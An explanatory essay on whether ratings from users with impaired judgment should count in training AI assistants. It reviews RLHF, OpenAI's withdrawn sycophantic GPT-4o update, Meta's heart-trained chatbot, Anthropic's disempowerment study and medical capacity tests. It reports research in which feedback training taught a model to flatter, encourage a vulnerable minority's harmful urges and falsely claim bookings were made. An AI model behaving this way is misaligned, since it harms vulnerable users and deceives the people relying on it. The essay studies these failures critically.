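# Should feedback from users with impaired judgment be discounted when training AI assistants?

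## How do users' ratings train an assistant, and whose judgment is in question?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Their developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust its behaviour using people's judgments of its replies. Some of these judgments come from annotators, whom the developers pay to compare or score replies. Others, called user feedback, come from ordinary users, who can tap a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart under a reply, or pick the better of two.

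An assistant with hundreds of millions of users will, at any given moment, have some who are manic, psychotic, drunk, in acute distress or living with dementia. A person in such a state may be a poor judge of the replies they are rating. Someone in a manic episode, for example, may love a reply that encourages a ruinous plan. Developers would discount such a rating by giving it less than full weight in training or leaving it out. An engineer may see this as ordinary data cleaning, while a person with bipolar disorder may see a company deciding, without telling them, that their opinion does not count.

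### From a rating to a changed model

The main training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in four steps. First, people rank several replies by some criterion, such as how harmful each one is. Second, if more than one person has ranked the same replies, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a score. The fourth step is the reinforcement learning itself, in which the assistant generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely.

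People are too slow to rate every reply an assistant produces during training, so the reward model uses the replies they did rate to predict how they would rate replies no one has seen. One person's rating can therefore affect the replies that other users get later.

Fitting a reward model takes an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The standard one is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

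Suppose a user who has barely slept for three nights describes a plan to put all their savings into a business idea. Reply A suggests waiting a week, and reply B calls the plan brilliant. In the formula, the scores r(A) and r(B) measure how much the rater would value each reply. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and turns 0 into one half. The rationality parameter, β, measures how reliably people pick the option they would value more.

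If A merits a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the gap is 1. With β = 1, the formula gives logistic(1), or about 0.73, so the rater picks A about 73 times out of 100. The probability rises to 0.95 with β = 3 and falls to 0.52, barely better than a coin toss, with β = 0.1. At β = 0, the choice carries no information about the scores.

In training, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the choices and searching for the scores that would make them most likely. Only the product of β and the score gap affects the probabilities, so developers commonly set β to 1 for everybody and let the scale of the scores adjust. Using the same β for everybody implicitly assumes that a careful rater's choice and a drunk rater's choice are equally reliable guides to what each of them values.

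β also cannot show that someone who chooses consistently has impaired judgment. A low β means that a person tends to choose what they value but often makes mistakes. A user in a manic episode who picks the flattering reply ten times out of ten is choosing consistently, so by the formula they look like a very reliable chooser who values flattery. A single number for noise therefore captures only part of the problem.

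A thumbs-up or a heart rates a single reply without comparing it to another, so the calculation changes slightly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart, or "Love" reaction, in its Meta AI chatbot. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart, given the user's latest message and up to ten turns of the conversation. Because users gave hearts to only about one reply in a thousand, the team raised the share of those replies to a tenth of the training data.

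Training then combined the score from hearts with scores for helpfulness and safety, which came from annotators' judgments. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and 0.3 for hearts. In a live test, the resulting assistant drew 28% more hearts than a version trained without the hearts score. It was also more cheerful and scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It had a new habit of saying "bye", which was an easy way to raise its score because farewells had attracted hearts in the training data.

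OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company also combines signals, rating replies during training by correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, among other things. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users against their interests.

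### How users differ from annotators

Developers choose which annotators to hire, write their instructions, and can check their answers against the developers' own or those of other annotators. One of the design decisions Coyne lists is whether to remove an annotator who gives too many unexpected answers. Discarding unreliable raters' work is thus a familiar option when the raters are employees or contractors, but users are neither hired nor instructed.

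Users know things an annotator cannot. A user rates a reply to their own question, perhaps about their marriage or a spreadsheet, and may have found out whether the advice worked. Han and colleagues argue for user feedback because annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, while everyday users often want something else. The two groups sometimes disagree. When Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public, crowdworkers who reviewed conversations agreed with 70% of users' likes and 79% of their dislikes, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). These figures don't show who was right in the other cases.

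A user's rating also comes with a conversation that contains cues about the user, such as their beliefs, fears and writing style. A reward model given ten turns of history can learn that a certain kind of reply pleases a certain kind of user. An assistant trained on that model's scores could then learn to answer those users differently from everyone else. The link between cues and approval is much weaker when an annotator rates a stranger's conversation, because the cues are about the stranger and the approval is the annotator's.

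Ratings also don't come evenly from all conversations. Hearts on Meta AI clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what Han and colleagues call "AI bonding". The versions trained on hearts gained most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People in distress probably turn to assistants for this sort of conversation, which would make them over-represented among the raters. However, Han and colleagues report their figures by type of use, not by users' condition.

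Few users can know how their ratings are used. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) looked at the feedback forms in a range of products and found that most didn't indicate what happens after a user submits a rating, including whether it would train the model for all users or only adjust it for that user. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that, among people who use chatbots for emotional support, the most common concern about a setting that opts out of training was confusion about how training works. Only 14% of the participants who considered that setting had ever used it in emotional support conversations.

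Paid raters can also judge the replies that users receive. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies, partly to make the model less sycophantic. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know this is happening.

### What developers do with ratings now

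A user who rates a reply usually gives the company the conversation as well as the rating. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but if a user who has opted out rates a reply, the entire conversation may still be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, asks users whether their chats may be used to improve its models, and it can also use conversations flagged for safety review to train its safeguards. When a user rates a reply, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's ID, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). It does not combine the feedback with the user's other chats.

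When a Google user's Keep Activity setting is on, their chats and feedback can help train the company's models. When it is off, a user who submits feedback still sends Google the last 24 hours of chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Trained reviewers read the material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Meta includes people's interactions with its AI features in its training data and states that the labels on its data may include human ratings. Naidu (2025) notes in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers feedback given to the AI.

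None of these documents mentions weighting a rating by the state of the person who gave it. The nearest practices change the type of signal used or filter data by content. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", a change that applies to all users. Han and colleagues used a safety classifier to screen out data that taught the reward model to penalise refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even a proper one. The filter helped only marginally. They kept most of the data and relied on the separate safety score.

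If Anthropic's privacy measures separate a rating from the user's identity and other chats, anyone who wanted to discount that rating for impaired judgment would have to infer the impairment from a single conversation.

### What can impair a rating

Impaired judgment is a lasting or temporary state that weakens a person's ability to judge the matter at hand. Dementia lasts and usually worsens, while intoxication wears off in hours and acute distress often lifts within hours or days. A manic episode, a period of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, commonly runs for weeks. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that involves delusions or hallucinations, may happen once, recur or persist. Duration matters because a person whose episode has ended can review what they approved during it, whereas someone with advancing dementia will rarely be better able to judge next month.

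These states also impair judgment in different ways. A delusion affects beliefs. A man convinced that his neighbours have bugged his flat may reason well from that premise, and give a thumbs-up to the reply that helps him search for microphones. Dementia and alcohol weaken memory and reasoning, so a user may lose track of a long answer and reward one just because it sounded confident. Mania works largely through mood, changing which plans seem worthwhile and how large a risk looks. Actual cases can combine these effects, since severe mania can also cause delusions.

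None of this makes someone a bad judge of everything. The man with the microphones can still tell whether the assistant's soup recipe worked, and a person with bipolar disorder may have no impairment between episodes. Minors raise a related problem, because their judgment is immature rather than impaired and the law mostly classifies them by age. OpenAI, for example, lets parents control whether it trains its models on conversations from a teenager's linked account.

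### Three questions that people run together

If the sleepless user with the business plan gives a thumbs-up to the reply that called the plan brilliant, the developer has several decisions to make. An argument that settles one of them may not apply to the others.

A developer has to decide how the assistant should answer, whether or not anybody ever rates a reply. The assistant might encourage the plan, question it or ask about sleep, and the choice is a matter of treating a vulnerable person decently.

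One question is whether the assistant must follow the user's instructions during a conversation or may disregard them for the user's own good. For example, the user might tell it to stop mentioning sleep and to draft a resignation letter. This situation is the closest parallel to a patient refusing treatment.

Whether to discount feedback is a question about training, in this case whether the thumbs-up should help shape the model for everyone. If the developer leaves it out, the user still has the conversation and the letter, and will probably never find out. Counting it mostly affects other people. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this one. A developer might hold that the assistant should write the letter, because quitting is the user's decision, and still keep the rating out of the training data. Another might have the assistant decline, and fully count the angry thumbs-down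 that follows, because a complaint about a refusal is worth hearing.

How much a user's rating should count depends on what the rating is for. Coyne separates several roles that annotators' judgments can play, and two of them seem to carry over to users. A judgment may be evidence, for example that a reply is harmful. Its weight then depends on how well placed the rater is to know, which is why it is common sense to discount a drunk witness. Or a judgment may have authority and count because of who gives it, somewhat as a vote does, and polling stations do not test voters for drunkenness.

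According to Coyne, annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Users who tap a heart on one message in a thousand are hardly representative, and nothing in the developers' policies suggests that they have agreed to be bound. This favours treating the ratings as evidence rather than as binding, for now. But filtering out people who are ill would make the raters even less representative, and would weaken any claim that the assistant is accountable to the public that uses it.

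## Does feedback given with impaired judgment make assistants worse?

If ratings serve as evidence about which replies are good, a developer has reason to discount an impaired user's rating only when it misleads training more than other people's ratings do. A user who has barely slept for three nights might like a reply that calls their business plan brilliant, and a model trained on that approval should produce more replies like it. But developers may give users' ratings too little weight for this to matter. Well-rested users may also like flattery just as much, and if so, leaving out the sleepless user's rating would change very little.

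### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case of user ratings helping to make an assistant worse is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Such responses could be especially harmful to someone in a manic or desperate state.

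The new reward for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one of several changes in the update, which also altered the model's memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

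This can happen even if users rate exactly as they did before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reply suggesting waiting a week scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.3 on users' thumbs ratings, while the reply calling the plan brilliant scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 80% of the weight, the cautious reply wins by 0.86 to 0.50. If the two signals carry equal weight, the replies tie at 0.65, and if the thumbs ratings carry any more weight than that, the flattering reply wins.

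OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. The new model did well on standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By late Sunday the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

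The episode is fairly good evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can make an assistant worse, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report what effect the ratings would have had alone. It is much weaker evidence about impaired users. OpenAI did not describe the people who gave the ratings, and the users in the trial were presumably a fairly ordinary sample. If most of them had unimpaired judgment and still liked the model, ordinary users' ratings may have been enough to cause the problem.

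Meta's experience with hearts fits this reading. Han and colleagues checked their reward model against ten earlier updates to the assistant and found that its predictions had a 0.95 correlation with how often real users gave hearts. They also warned that using the reward model alone would put too much weight on a positive tone. A reward model can therefore predict users' approval well and still be a poor guide to which replies are good.

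### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Averages over all users can hide what happens to a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other large language models (LLMs) played the users and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The team trained the model on both groups, ran new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

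In a setting modelled on therapy, users described an urge to drink, gamble, steal or become violent, and they rewarded the assistant for supporting it. Other users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first, which raised their later ratings. Users with political questions rewarded agreement. Users who wanted to book a flight or a restaurant table could not see when the booking system had failed, and they gave the assistant poor ratings when it admitted the failure.

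Within a few rounds of training, the assistant was encouraging the urges, leaving out the dangers, agreeing with extreme political views and reporting bookings it had not made. Users rewarded the false booking reports because they lacked the information to know the reports were false, not because their judgment was impaired.

In these runs, every user rewarded bad replies. That is unrealistic for therapy, because many people with a gambling problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. So the team repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the rest were independent and rated sensibly. The assistant learned to behave well with the large majority and to encourage the harmful urges of the 2%.

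Even a small share of ratings can affect what an assistant learns. Suppose that 98% of users are sensible and give 1 point to honest advice and 0 to encouragement, while the other 2% are gullible and do the opposite. An assistant that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 points, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.02. An assistant that is honest with sensible users and encouraging with gullible ones averages 1.00. Training pushes towards the highest score, so it favours treating the two groups differently if the model can tell them apart. The sensible users' ratings don't prevent this, because they come from different conversations.

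The model could tell vulnerable users from others because each conversation came with notes about the user. One vulnerable user was a 49-year-old IT manager who was struggling to give up smoking and tended to follow suggestions without questioning them. The targeting persisted even when the notes did not mention gullibility, so the model must have used other cues. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this targeting. A model trained with 2% gullible users scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

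Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by having another model screen out conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly, regardless of how the user had rated them. This helped in some settings but led to subtler harm in others. In the booking setting, for instance, the assistant stopped making false reports but tried to talk users out of the trip instead. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests.

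Neither of these remedies, which removed or diluted bad replies, tested discounting the gullible users' ratings. In a simulation where only those users reward harm, dropping all their ratings would presumably remove the incentive, but dropping most of them might not, because the targeting showed little sign of fading even when the gullible share fell below 2%.

A more basic limitation is that the simulation assumed some users would favour harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues wrote the 2% as gullible people and had a model rate replies accordingly. None of these users had mania, dementia or any other specified impairment of judgment. The simulation shows that training can produce an assistant that harms a small, recognisable group if that group rewards harmful replies. The team argues that at least a small minority of real users probably do reward them. Harmful behaviour also rose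 when they repeated the basic experiment on several of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

Later work has supported parts of this. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small volume of malicious user feedback can spread false information through a model's replies. Han and colleagues found that an assistant trained partly on real hearts overused "bye", a much milder failure than encouraging someone to steal, but they did not report whether it treated vulnerable users differently. Williams and colleagues also point to a study by Wen and others, from the same year as their own, in which RLHF taught models to mislead paid annotators, whom nobody suggested were ill, about factual and coding questions.

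Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real people. Williams and colleagues thought doing so would be very costly and might be unethical. Researchers would have to keep releasing updated versions of an assistant to people with addictions while waiting to see whether it learned to encourage the addictions.

### What Claude's users approve of

The nearest thing to evidence from real users comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", which a conversation has if it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgments with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

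About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In these conversations, Claude usually endorsed what the user already suspected and only rarely made something up. In one group, users moved over dozens of messages from first suspicions to elaborate accounts of stalking and surveillance, while Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The man who believes that his neighbours have bugged his flat might have had a conversation like this.

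The team also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. The table lists the three levels above "none", with rates from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Vulnerability | What the level means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Minor to moderate stress, with good coping and support | About 1 in 40 |
| Moderate | Acute distress, major life disruption or compromised decision-making capacity | About 1 in 55 |
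| Severe | Severely compromised capacity, for example in an acute crisis or with an imminent threat to safety | About 1 in 330 |

The top two levels cover about 2% of conversations, which happens to match the share of gullible users in the simulation. However, the scale was not designed to measure impaired judgment. A widow arranging a funeral could count as moderately vulnerable and still judge very well whether a reply helped her. A user who is happy early in a manic episode and has a job and plenty of friends might not look vulnerable at all.

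Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether the potential was for distorted beliefs, values or actions. This pattern held across topics, so it is not only the result of users rating some topics more favorably than others.

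Part of the gap may come from timing. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from about 76% in October 2024 to about 84% a year later, and conversations with disempowerment potential also became more common, especially after May 2025. The comparison uses a single baseline for the whole period. If all the flagged conversations were from June 2025 onwards, their expected thumbs-up rate would be about 83%, or 3 points above the baseline, even if users liked them no more than other conversations from the same months. Comparing conversations month by month would show how much of the gap is due to timing.

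Sharma and colleagues note other limits. They treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations also choose to do so, and the group may have become more vulnerable over time. Moderate vulnerability reached about 4% of rated conversations by November 2025, roughly double its share of the December sample, although the team warns against comparing the two sets directly.

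In conversations where the harm seemed to have already happened, thumbs-up rates were well below the baseline when users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgments that were not really theirs, but above it when users had adopted false beliefs. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and came back saying things like "it wasn't me". Many of the users with false beliefs had acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or confronting people, and most still held them.

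The team's method of identifying these cases probably exaggerates the contrast. They often identified harmful actions by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice tend to rate it badly. They identified adopted beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The contrast still makes sense, because a person can notice that a text message ruined their evening, but a person who has come to believe in a plot against them has no such signal, since the belief seems to them like a discovery. Users' ratings can therefore correct an assistant's mistakes when users find out about them, and will do this least well for delusions.

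This is the study's best evidence for worrying about impaired raters, but it is indirect. Sharma and colleagues found that more vulnerable users were more likely to have conversations with disempowerment potential, and that such conversations drew more thumbs-up. They did not report thumbs-up rates by level of vulnerability, so the extra thumbs-up could have come from less vulnerable users who enjoyed hearing that they were right.

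The team also tested whether a reward model used to train assistants scores replies the way the raters do. They generated 360 conversations in which a user invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking Claude to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and the team took the reply the reward model scored highest from larger and larger batches of them. If the reward model had scored disempowering replies higher, their share of the top-scoring replies would have risen as the batches grew. That share barely changed in either direction.

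Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it did not show the strong preference for disempowering replies that users' raw thumbs ratings suggest. That fits OpenAI's account, in which another signal had kept sycophancy under control until the update weakened that signal. But even a good reward model may provide little protection, since this one did not discourage disempowering replies.

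One published example shows how broad the category is. A tired, hungry user with a report due asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The reward model gave a score of 0.838 to a reply that firmly told the user to eat, rest and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to a reply that gave similar advice but handed the decision back. The team counts the firm reply as the disempowering one, but many sensible people would prefer it, and telling a hungry person to eat seems to do little harm. Some of the extra thumbs-up in the real data may therefore reflect good judgment about replies that the classifier marked down.

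### People with sound judgment like flattery too

Experiments can better test the rival explanation because they show different people comparable replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total in the United States. The researchers recruited English speakers, whose average age was 38, and did not look for people with any particular condition.

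In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from an internet forum, where readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with an assistant set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

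Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, a difference of about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live chats. They also trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". But the flattery had affected their judgment. People who chatted with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves 25% more in the right than those who chatted with the critical one, and they were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

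The team measured demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, among other things, to see whether some types of people were especially fond of flattery. None of these significantly changed how much participants preferred the sycophantic replies, and the team concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. This rules out the idea that a liking for flattery is itself a sign of impaired judgment, though people who are manic or psychotic, whom the team did not study as a group, may still have a stronger preference for it.

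The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral reply in between, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they had chosen fairly low-stakes conflicts for the live chats to spare participants distress. How people rate advice about a quarrel with a flatmate may not be a good guide to how they rate advice about stopping their medication.

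If healthy users lean towards flattery, discounting impaired users will do little to improve the assistant's general behaviour. Suppose that 2% of ratings come from impaired users who choose the flattering reply every time, and that everyone else chooses it 55% of the time. Flattery then gets 55.9% of all choices. Removing the impaired users lowers this to 55%, which is still a majority. Their ratings would change which reply wins the majority only if everyone else chose flattery between about 49% and 50% of the time.

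Impaired ratings could matter more if the assistant can recognise what kind of user it is talking to. In conversations about secret surveillance, people with delusions may give a large share of the ratings, with few healthy users to balance them. If impaired ratings do serious damage, it is likely to be in how the assistant treats other people in the same state. A man who believes hidden microphones are recording him would be helping to train an assistant that goes along with the next person's delusion, while someone asking about soup would notice no difference.

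### A comparison that nobody seems to have published

The premise behind discounting is that people with impaired judgment rate replies differently from other people, and less well. No published study appears to measure this. Williams and colleagues assumed it, Sharma and colleagues did not separate ratings by vulnerability, and Cheng and colleagues studied the general public.

Different conditions might affect feedback in different ways. A manic user may well reward encouragement more than other people do. A user who is drunk or has dementia might choose almost at random, which would add noise to the scores without favouring flattery. Someone with paranoid beliefs might give a thumbs-down to a gentle challenge, or might distrust an assistant that agrees too eagerly. A person in acute distress could be the best judge of whether a reply was cold.

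Anthropic could answer part of the question with data it has already analysed. Sharma and colleagues classified the rated conversations for both vulnerability and disempowerment potential, so the company could compare thumbs-up rates for similar replies to users at each level of vulnerability. Because the vulnerability scale mixes grief and stress with impaired judgment, a proper answer would also need people whose condition is known. Researchers could ask people with bipolar disorder to rate a fixed set of replies during a manic episode and again after recovery. A group without the disorder could rate the same replies twice, over the same interval, to show how much anyone's ratings change over a few months.

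## How does medicine decide whether a person can make a decision?

A diagnosis of bipolar disorder, or even a current manic episode, does not show whether someone can judge the matter in front of them. Doctors face this problem whenever a patient with a mental illness, a high fever or early dementia refuses an operation. They need a patient's informed consent before treatment, and consent is valid only if the patient can make the decision. This ability is called decision-making capacity, or capacity for short. A patient who has capacity can refuse treatment even if the refusal will be fatal. If a patient lacks it, someone else, usually a relative, decides for them.

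Some lawyers and doctors use "competence" for a court's ruling and "capacity" for a doctor's judgment. But usage varies between countries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* treats the two words as interchangeable.

### Four abilities

The leading account is the four-abilities model of the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso. An early version appeared in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). *Constructing Competence* (Berg, Appelbaum and Grisso, 1996) traced each ability to American court rulings and state laws.

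Expressing a choice is the simplest of the four abilities. The patient has to settle on an option and communicate it. A stroke patient who thinks clearly but cannot speak, gesture or blink lacks only this ability, as does a patient who changes their mind so often that no treatment can begin.

Understanding means grasping the facts relevant to the decision: the illness, the proposed treatment, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives, including no treatment. The doctor explains these and asks the patient to restate them in their own words, since people can repeat a sentence without understanding it. For example, a man might accept that he has heart disease and that surgery might help, and want the surgery so that he can garden again. If he can't say that the operation might kill him, however often the surgeon explains it, his problem is with understanding.

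Appreciation means believing that the facts apply to oneself. In the encyclopedia's example, an elderly woman with dementia can tell her surgeons that they want to amputate her gangrenous feet and think she may die without the operation. But she then talks about what she will do once her feet have healed.

This example apparently comes from *State Dept. of Hum. Serv. v. Northern* (1978), a Tennessee Court of Appeals case that was less clear-cut. The patient, Mary Northern, was 72 and had gangrene in both feet after frostbite. Her doctors put her chance of survival at 5% to 10% without amputation and about 50% with it. She was lucid and articulate. A psychiatrist found her generally sane, but reported that she tended to blame soot or dirt for the blackness of her feet, was certain they would heal, and would not consider any plans for the future. When judges visited her in intensive care, she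 looked at her feet and refused to accept that the flesh was dead. One judge asked whether she would rather die than lose her feet, and she answered "possibly".

The court ruled that she lacked capacity on this one subject, but said it would have respected her refusal if she had accepted the facts and still preferred death. In the same year, a Massachusetts court respected a similar refusal. Ms. Candura also refused to let surgeons amputate a gangrenous leg, but she knew that she had gangrene and would probably die of it.

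The difference between the two women is smaller than it looks. The Tennessee judges wrote that Northern was "unable or unwilling" to recognise her condition, but a frightened person who is unwilling to discuss her condition may still know she has it. In *Compassion, control, and decisions about competency* (1984), Abernethy questioned how evaluators had handled a case like Northern's. She argued that patients should lose the right to refuse treatment only if they are generally incompetent.

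A patient can disbelieve her doctor and still pass the test of appreciation. A Christian Scientist who expects prayer to cure her passes because her belief comes from her religion and not from losing touch with reality. A delusion counts against a patient only if it affects the decision. Berg and colleagues describe an Ohio woman with uterine cancer who preferred faith healing to treatment and also believed, wrongly, that a well-known evangelist was her husband. The court upheld her refusal because her faith in spiritual healing did not depend on that delusion.

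Reasoning means using the facts to compare the options according to what one cares about. The doctor asks how the patient reached the decision and what makes one option better than another. Suppose a woman accepts her diagnosis, knows that tablets at home would work as well as an operation, and says that she wants above all to stay out of hospital. If she chooses the operation, still insists that staying out of hospital matters most, and cannot reconcile the two, reasoning is the only part of the assessment she fails.

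Someone can also reason well from a false belief. Berg and colleagues imagine a man who refuses treatment because he thinks it will shrink him to microscopic size. His refusal follows logically from that belief, so he meets the standard for reasoning but not for appreciation.

The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, which Berg and colleagues summarise, tested whether patients can lack one of these abilities while having others. Researchers assessed people recently admitted to hospital with schizophrenia, depression or angina (chest pain from heart disease), along with healthy people of similar age and education. They classed a score as impaired if it fell in roughly the bottom 5% of the whole sample.

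| Group | Understanding | Appreciation | Reasoning | Impaired on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (75 people) | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 52.0% |
| Depression (92) | 5.4% | 11.9% | 7.6% | 23.8% |
| Angina (82) | 7.3% | 4.8% | 0% | 12.2% |
| Healthy comparison (249) | 2.4% | Not tested | 2.0% | 4.0% |

The three tests mostly caught different patients with schizophrenia. The last column shows 52% for that group, but it would show about 28% if the same patients had done badly on all three. Because the researchers chose the cut-off for statistical convenience, we can't tell from these figures how many patients lacked capacity. But a doctor who checked only understanding would evidently miss many patients with other problems.

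### Twenty minutes with the MacCAT-T

The most widely used tool for assessing the four abilities is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), a structured interview that takes about 20 minutes and covers the patient's own illness and the treatment their doctor recommends. The interviewer explains the condition, the treatment, and its risks and benefits, and asks the patient to paraphrase each part. The interviewer then asks whether the patient believes that they have the condition and that treatment might help. Finally, the patient makes a choice and explains it, including how it might affect their daily life.

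The interviewer gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. There is no overall total and no pass mark. A patient like Northern could in principle score zero on appreciation and full marks on everything else, 16 of the 20 possible points, and still be unable to make the decision. The interviewer has to weigh the four scores together with whatever else is known about the patient.

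In *The MacCAT-T* (1997), Grisso, Appelbaum and Hill-Fotouhi tested the interview on 40 people recently admitted with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder, and on 40 similar people without mental illness. As a group, the patients did worse on understanding and reasoning, but many scored as well as the comparison group. Low scores were associated with symptoms such as disorganised thinking, hallucinations and disorientation.

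If a patient does poorly on an assessment, doctors should try to improve the patient's ability to decide before anyone takes the decision away. Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients’ Competence to Consent to Treatment*, advises doctors to look for treatable causes, such as fever or sedation, and to bring in someone the patient trusts if fear is interfering. When time allows, they should also assess the patient on two occasions before concluding that the patient cannot decide.

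### The test in England and Wales

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test for capacity in England and Wales. A person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. The impairment can be temporary, so drunkenness may qualify.

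The Act begins with principles that limit how others can use this test. Anyone using it must presume that a person has capacity until the evidence shows otherwise on the balance of probabilities. They must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before concluding that the person can't. An unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. If the person lacks capacity, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would do.

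The Act's list doesn't include appreciation. Some researchers think that "use" covers it, because people don't use information they don't believe. English studies have adopted the MacCAT-T on that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no real consensus about whether the two tests match.

Berg and colleagues had criticised similar wording in the 1995 Law Commission report that led to the Act, because it put several abilities under one heading. Their example was a patient who understood what he had been told about his schizophrenia and could reason about it, but who refused treatment because he believed that his brain had been "blackened". He fails on appreciation in the four-abilities model. An English assessor would presumably reach the same verdict by concluding that he could not use or weigh the information, but that conclusion gives less detail about what had gone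 wrong.

### Five working assumptions

Nearly everyone who works on capacity shares five assumptions, according to the encyclopedia, and these help explain why the four abilities are so modest.

One requirement for a test of decision-making capacity is that most adults can pass it. People are free to make most choices for themselves, including harmful ones, and a test that half the population failed would take that freedom from many patients. For this reason, appreciation can't require patients to imagine accurately what it would feel like to live with each outcome. Psychologists have found that most people are bad at predicting their own feelings, so hardly anyone would have capacity under that standard.

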